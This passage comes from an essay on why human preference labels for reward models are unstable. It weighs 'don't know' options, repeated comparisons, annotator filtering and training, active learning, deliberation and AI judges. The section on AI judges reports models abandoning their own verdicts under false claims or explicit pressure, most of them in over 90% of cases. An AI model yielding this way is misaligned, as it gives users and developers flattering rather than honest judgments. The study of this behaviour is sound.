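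This option also has a drawback. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to people with the least education. Offering it didn't improve the quality of the remaining answers, as it should have if it had mainly removed empty ones. They concluded that the option invites people who do have opinions to avoid the work of figuring them out.

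Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. In a 2022 online experiment reported in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported eight policies. A random half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. People without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it declined to take a side 15% of the time. On the estate tax, 38.5% of them said they didn't know. One participant, who later had to answer the estate tax question without the option, wrote to the researchers that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

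Offering a "don't know" option usually moved the split among people who took a side by three points or less. It mattered more for people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. About half of them wanted to keep the estate tax when they had to take a side, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. The split among the best-informed people hardly moved. On three of the eight issues, the least-informed group didn't shift as expected, perhaps because people without a view who had to take a side used a shortcut instead of guessing.

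This supports offering the option for questions many annotators know little about, such as drug doses, but not for questions on which nearly everyone can form a view, such as rudeness.

Developers also need to know what annotators mean by "neither". Suppose 60 annotators prefer answer A, 20 prefer B, and 20 choose "neither". If those 20 have no view, developers should leave them out, which makes the reward gap between A and B 1.10. If they think the answers are equally good, counting each of them as half a vote for each answer makes the gap 0.85. If they are forced to pick an answer and do so at random, the gap is also about 0.85, whatever they meant. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on such forced choices can badly misestimate how strong preferences are.

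Existing interfaces often fail to separate these meanings. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators declare a tie but used a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge". Wang and colleagues let annotators opt out only when both responses were very bad, so an annotator with no view about two decent responses still had to pick one.

People seem to declare ties sensibly when they have the option. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties made up 11.4% of votes for the median pair of models on Arena, and more when the models were closely matched. Real ties would produce this pattern, but so could people declaring a tie to save effort when a comparison is close.

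### Repeating some of the questions

Developers can measure how often annotators change their answers by showing them a few comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this with a small subset, but leave open how much testing is enough. For a single rate, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected rate of change, $d$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 15% to within 3 points, developers need $3.84 \times 0.1275 / 0.0009$, or about 540 repeated pairs. That is a little over 1% of a dataset with 40,000 comparisons.

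The formula assumes the repeats are independent. If each annotator repeats ten comparisons and the correlation between one person's repeats is 0.1, the number of repeats needed rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, to just over 1,000. Developers who want separate rates for medicine, politics and style need that many for each. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from 75 repeats by ten people, so its margin of error is at least 11 points.

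Repeats can also help explain why people change their choices. Developers could show half of the repeated pairs in the original order and the other half with the two answers swapped. If people change 15% of their choices when the order stays the same and 25% when it is swapped, the order probably affects their choices. Detecting a difference of that size usually takes about 250 repeats of each kind.

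Repeat rates also help estimate how well any reward model could do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences. If they had settled views and sometimes reported the wrong one, about 15% of the labels were wrong, and a perfect model of their views would match about 85%. The paper's own model matched 72.8%, which is about 12 points below that limit, rather than 27 points below 100%.

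Repeating questions doesn't improve anyone's judgment, but without it developers can't tell whether the other remedies work.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Once developers have repeated comparisons, they may want to drop the annotators who change their answers most, but these annotators are hard to identify reliably. Suppose everyone repeats 20 comparisons, and developers drop anyone who changes five or more answers. They will drop 17% of the annotators whose true rate of change is 15% and keep 24% of those whose true rate is 30%.

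Giving inconsistent people less weight is gentler than excluding them. On a factual question where annotators make independent mistakes, the best weight for someone with error rate $e$ is $\ln((1-e)/e)$. The weight is 2.94 at a 5% error rate and 0.85 at 30%, so one careful annotator outvotes three careless ones. But if the question is whether a political joke is acceptable, the same rule could let one person outvote three others only because those three are torn.

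Filtering also changes whose views count. The filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tried on PluriHarms tended to keep the stricter annotators. A "no view" option is also a filter. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, offering one raised the share of people taking no side by over 20 points among the least informed and by about 10 points among the best informed. They found similar but weaker differences by education, income and gender.

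Some developers remove comparisons instead of annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excluded the 22% of samples in which annotators disagreed and the overall preference was zero. For example, two annotators might slightly prefer the first response and the third slightly prefer the second. Developers can easily keep every individual answer and restore such samples if retests show that the disagreement lasts.

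### Does training improve measurement or tell people what to say?

Training annotators seems better than filtering them because it excludes nobody. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, as they looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again.

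By the end, the annotators worked faster and felt more competent. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. But agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in the second round they kept, on average, only 65% of their labels for each technique. They kept 74.5% of their "flattery" labels but only 40.8% of those for "liking", a vaguer technique that they often replaced with a more specific one.

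Language models matched the annotators' labels on other dialogues slightly better when given the later labels as examples than when given the first ones. With 30 examples, a model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of better data, but the test labels came from the same annotators' middle round. If the annotators had settled into habits by then, good or bad, their later labels would match the test labels better than their first ones.

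Developers can also train people to answer the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. After learning these rules, participants compared short stretches of driving. They could judge a stretch by the points it earned or by how good the driving decisions were. The two standards can conflict, because a detour to collect coins may earn more points than driving straight towards a goal that the vehicle doesn't reach before the stretch ends.

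In groups of ten, people taught one of these standards made choices significantly more in line with it. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices towards points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" caused no significant shift. In another version of the game, a new question significantly shifted choices towards a standard it wasn't meant to promote. Training on points in one game carried over to a different game, but training on decision quality didn't, perhaps because learning both the standard and a new game was tiring.

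Most of these changes helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to good play. The researchers had set the true points, so they could check the results against them and tell that these changes improved measurement. Most chatbot answers have no such check. If the guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter of two accurate answers, agreement might rise from 60% to 95%, but the reward model would then be learning the guideline.

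Telling annotators which criteria to use is fine when their job is to apply the designers' judgment. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* showed annotators a reference answer and had them consider length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. That task doesn't require their personal views on whether correctness matters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) provided a written criterion for every comparison, and its annotators, a small group of PhD students, reached an agreement of 0.70. But it discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators couldn't agree.

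Higher agreement among trained annotators isn't enough to show what people value. To check, developers could show untrained people the annotators' verdicts and reasons. If training only cleared up misunderstandings, most people should accept those verdicts. If they understand the reasons and still disagree, training probably replaced the annotators' own standard with the developer's.

Annotators may also change their answers without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would shape an AI system and wanted it to learn certain norms.

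### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers sometimes use *active learning*, in which an algorithm picks each new question to reveal as much as possible given the answers so far. It tends to choose comparisons that the current model can't predict. These are often close calls, where people's answers are least stable.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people who answered up to 50 questions like those in the kidney studies. Some changed how they weighed the patients' features after 10, 20 or 30 questions. For example, they might start considering only the feature that had mattered most to them, as some real participants seemed to do.

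When patients were described by five features, the better of two active learning methods usually recovered after the person's preferences changed, and it did better than randomly chosen questions. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They had selected their questions to learn about preferences the person no longer had.

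The better method kept its advantage despite noise when people had fixed weights and made mistakes mainly on close calls. If the weights varied from question to question, it had an advantage only when the variation was small. Developers would therefore need to know which kind of instability they face before using active learning, and repeating a small set of randomly chosen questions could help them find out.

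### Helping people form a view

If people construct their preferences while answering, developers could try to help them do it well. In 1999, Payne, Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for this. They compared measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because researchers help to build values instead of uncovering existing ones. Their guidelines are meant to prevent faults such as overlooking an important goal or giving too much weight to whatever the question format makes prominent.

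The right way to ask depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict choices should ask under the conditions in which people will choose, while someone designing a policy should help people think carefully first. An annotator's quick verdict may therefore be the best guide to which answer users will give a thumbs-up, but a poor guide to how a chatbot should treat a grieving person.

Under the code, annotators might list what matters to this user, judge both answers on each point, and only then choose. Wu also recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. People asked for a justification afterwards can make one up to fit their choice. But Wilson's finding that giving reasons can make attitudes less reliable may apply here too, and the method is slow. If each comparison takes ten minutes instead of one, the same budget pays for a tenth as many comparisons.

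Deliberative polls give people even more help. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Randomly chosen people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in moderated groups, question experts and answer the survey again. At the first one, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 Britons discussed crime for a weekend. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

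A large change shows that the first answers weren't settled, but not that the new ones are better. The political theorist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favours confident speakers whom others are used to listening to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has shown that discussion often pushes like-minded groups towards more extreme versions of their existing views. Fishkin's mixed groups, moderators and balanced materials are meant to prevent both problems. In 2005, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues examined several British deliberative polls and found that participants' views on related issues did not consistently become more coherent.

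There is some evidence that deliberation makes opinions easier to combine. Christian List, Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2013 that after deliberating, more people ranked the options in ways that fitted a shared order, such as from left to right. The effect was clearest on issues that had received little public attention. When everyone's ranking fits such an order, majority votes can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

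Developers couldn't use this method for ordinary annotation. Having 300 people spend 20 minutes on each of 40,000 comparisons would take four million hours. The method is more practical for a few general questions, such as when a chatbot should give its own opinion.

### Asking people in their own words

Developers can also ask open questions instead of offering fixed options. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed 1,500 open answers that PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter.

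The answers revealed differences that a choice between two responses would hide. Some people took truthfulness to mean claims with sources, others took it to mean expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. Some people wanted a model to seem human, and others objected. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which an annotator can't express by picking the blunter of two answers.

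Letting people explain what they mean helps when they understand the same word differently, but whatever comes to mind first still influences their answers. The answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers describe them as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by recent news and by how familiar people were with AI. The half who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

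Someone also has to interpret the answers. When two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers by value, they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49. Part of the inconsistency therefore shifts from the people answering to the people interpreting.

### Letting AI models judge

AI judges don't get tired and are cheap to question repeatedly. Wu tested whether they can be misled about their own choices. Fifteen models compared pairs of answers and explained their choices, and Wu then calmly told them they had picked the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

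The good results partly depended on the models being able to reread their own explanations. When Wu had them give only a choice at first, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it. In another test, Wu described the choice correctly but explicitly pressured the models to change it. Across 13 models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

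Wu concludes that AI judges don't remedy the weaknesses of human annotators. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because developers who use AI judges don't normally misreport the judges' choices or argue with them. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current models may behave differently. The experiment does show that a judge's verdict can depend on how the conversation continues, which developers can avoid by recording the first verdict.

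A bigger problem is that a consistent judge may not share people's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could see what the chatbot remembered about a user matched the user's choice only 59.6% of the time, and AI judges chose personalised answers substantially more often than users did. Asking the judge again wouldn't correct this bias. AI judges may also fail to flag hard cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could choose to flip a coin between two patients, but they rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney or were too similar. If developers replace annotators with such models, they lose the information that a "no view" button would provide.

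### Writing the principles down

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to follow the document. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, is an example. Developers then don't have to infer principles from thousands of hurried choices, and critics can read the document and object to it. A written principle also stays the same until someone revises it.

Keswani and colleagues cite the view that people's values are generally stable but that they apply them inconsistently. If so, asking people about their principles instead of specific cases avoids some of the instability in their choices. But someone still has to apply the principles, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators had a lot of discretion in doing so and used it differently. If an AI model applies the principles instead, the model has that discretion.

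Choosing the principles also gives the company more influence than any single annotator has. To share that influence, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* criticises the exercise for including only people from the United States. Participants could pass on a proposal, which gave them a "no view" option. But general statements about how AI should behave resemble the abstract policy questions on which Converse found the least stable answers. Someone might agree that a chatbot should be impartial without having a view on what that rules out.

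In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot answers on contested topics. It compared their rankings with what its Model Spec called for and changed the document in some places where the two differed. Concrete answers are easier to judge than abstract rules, but asking people to judge them raises the same problems as annotation. This kind of exercise also needs to repeat its questions, to avoid changing the document over disagreements that would disappear in a week.
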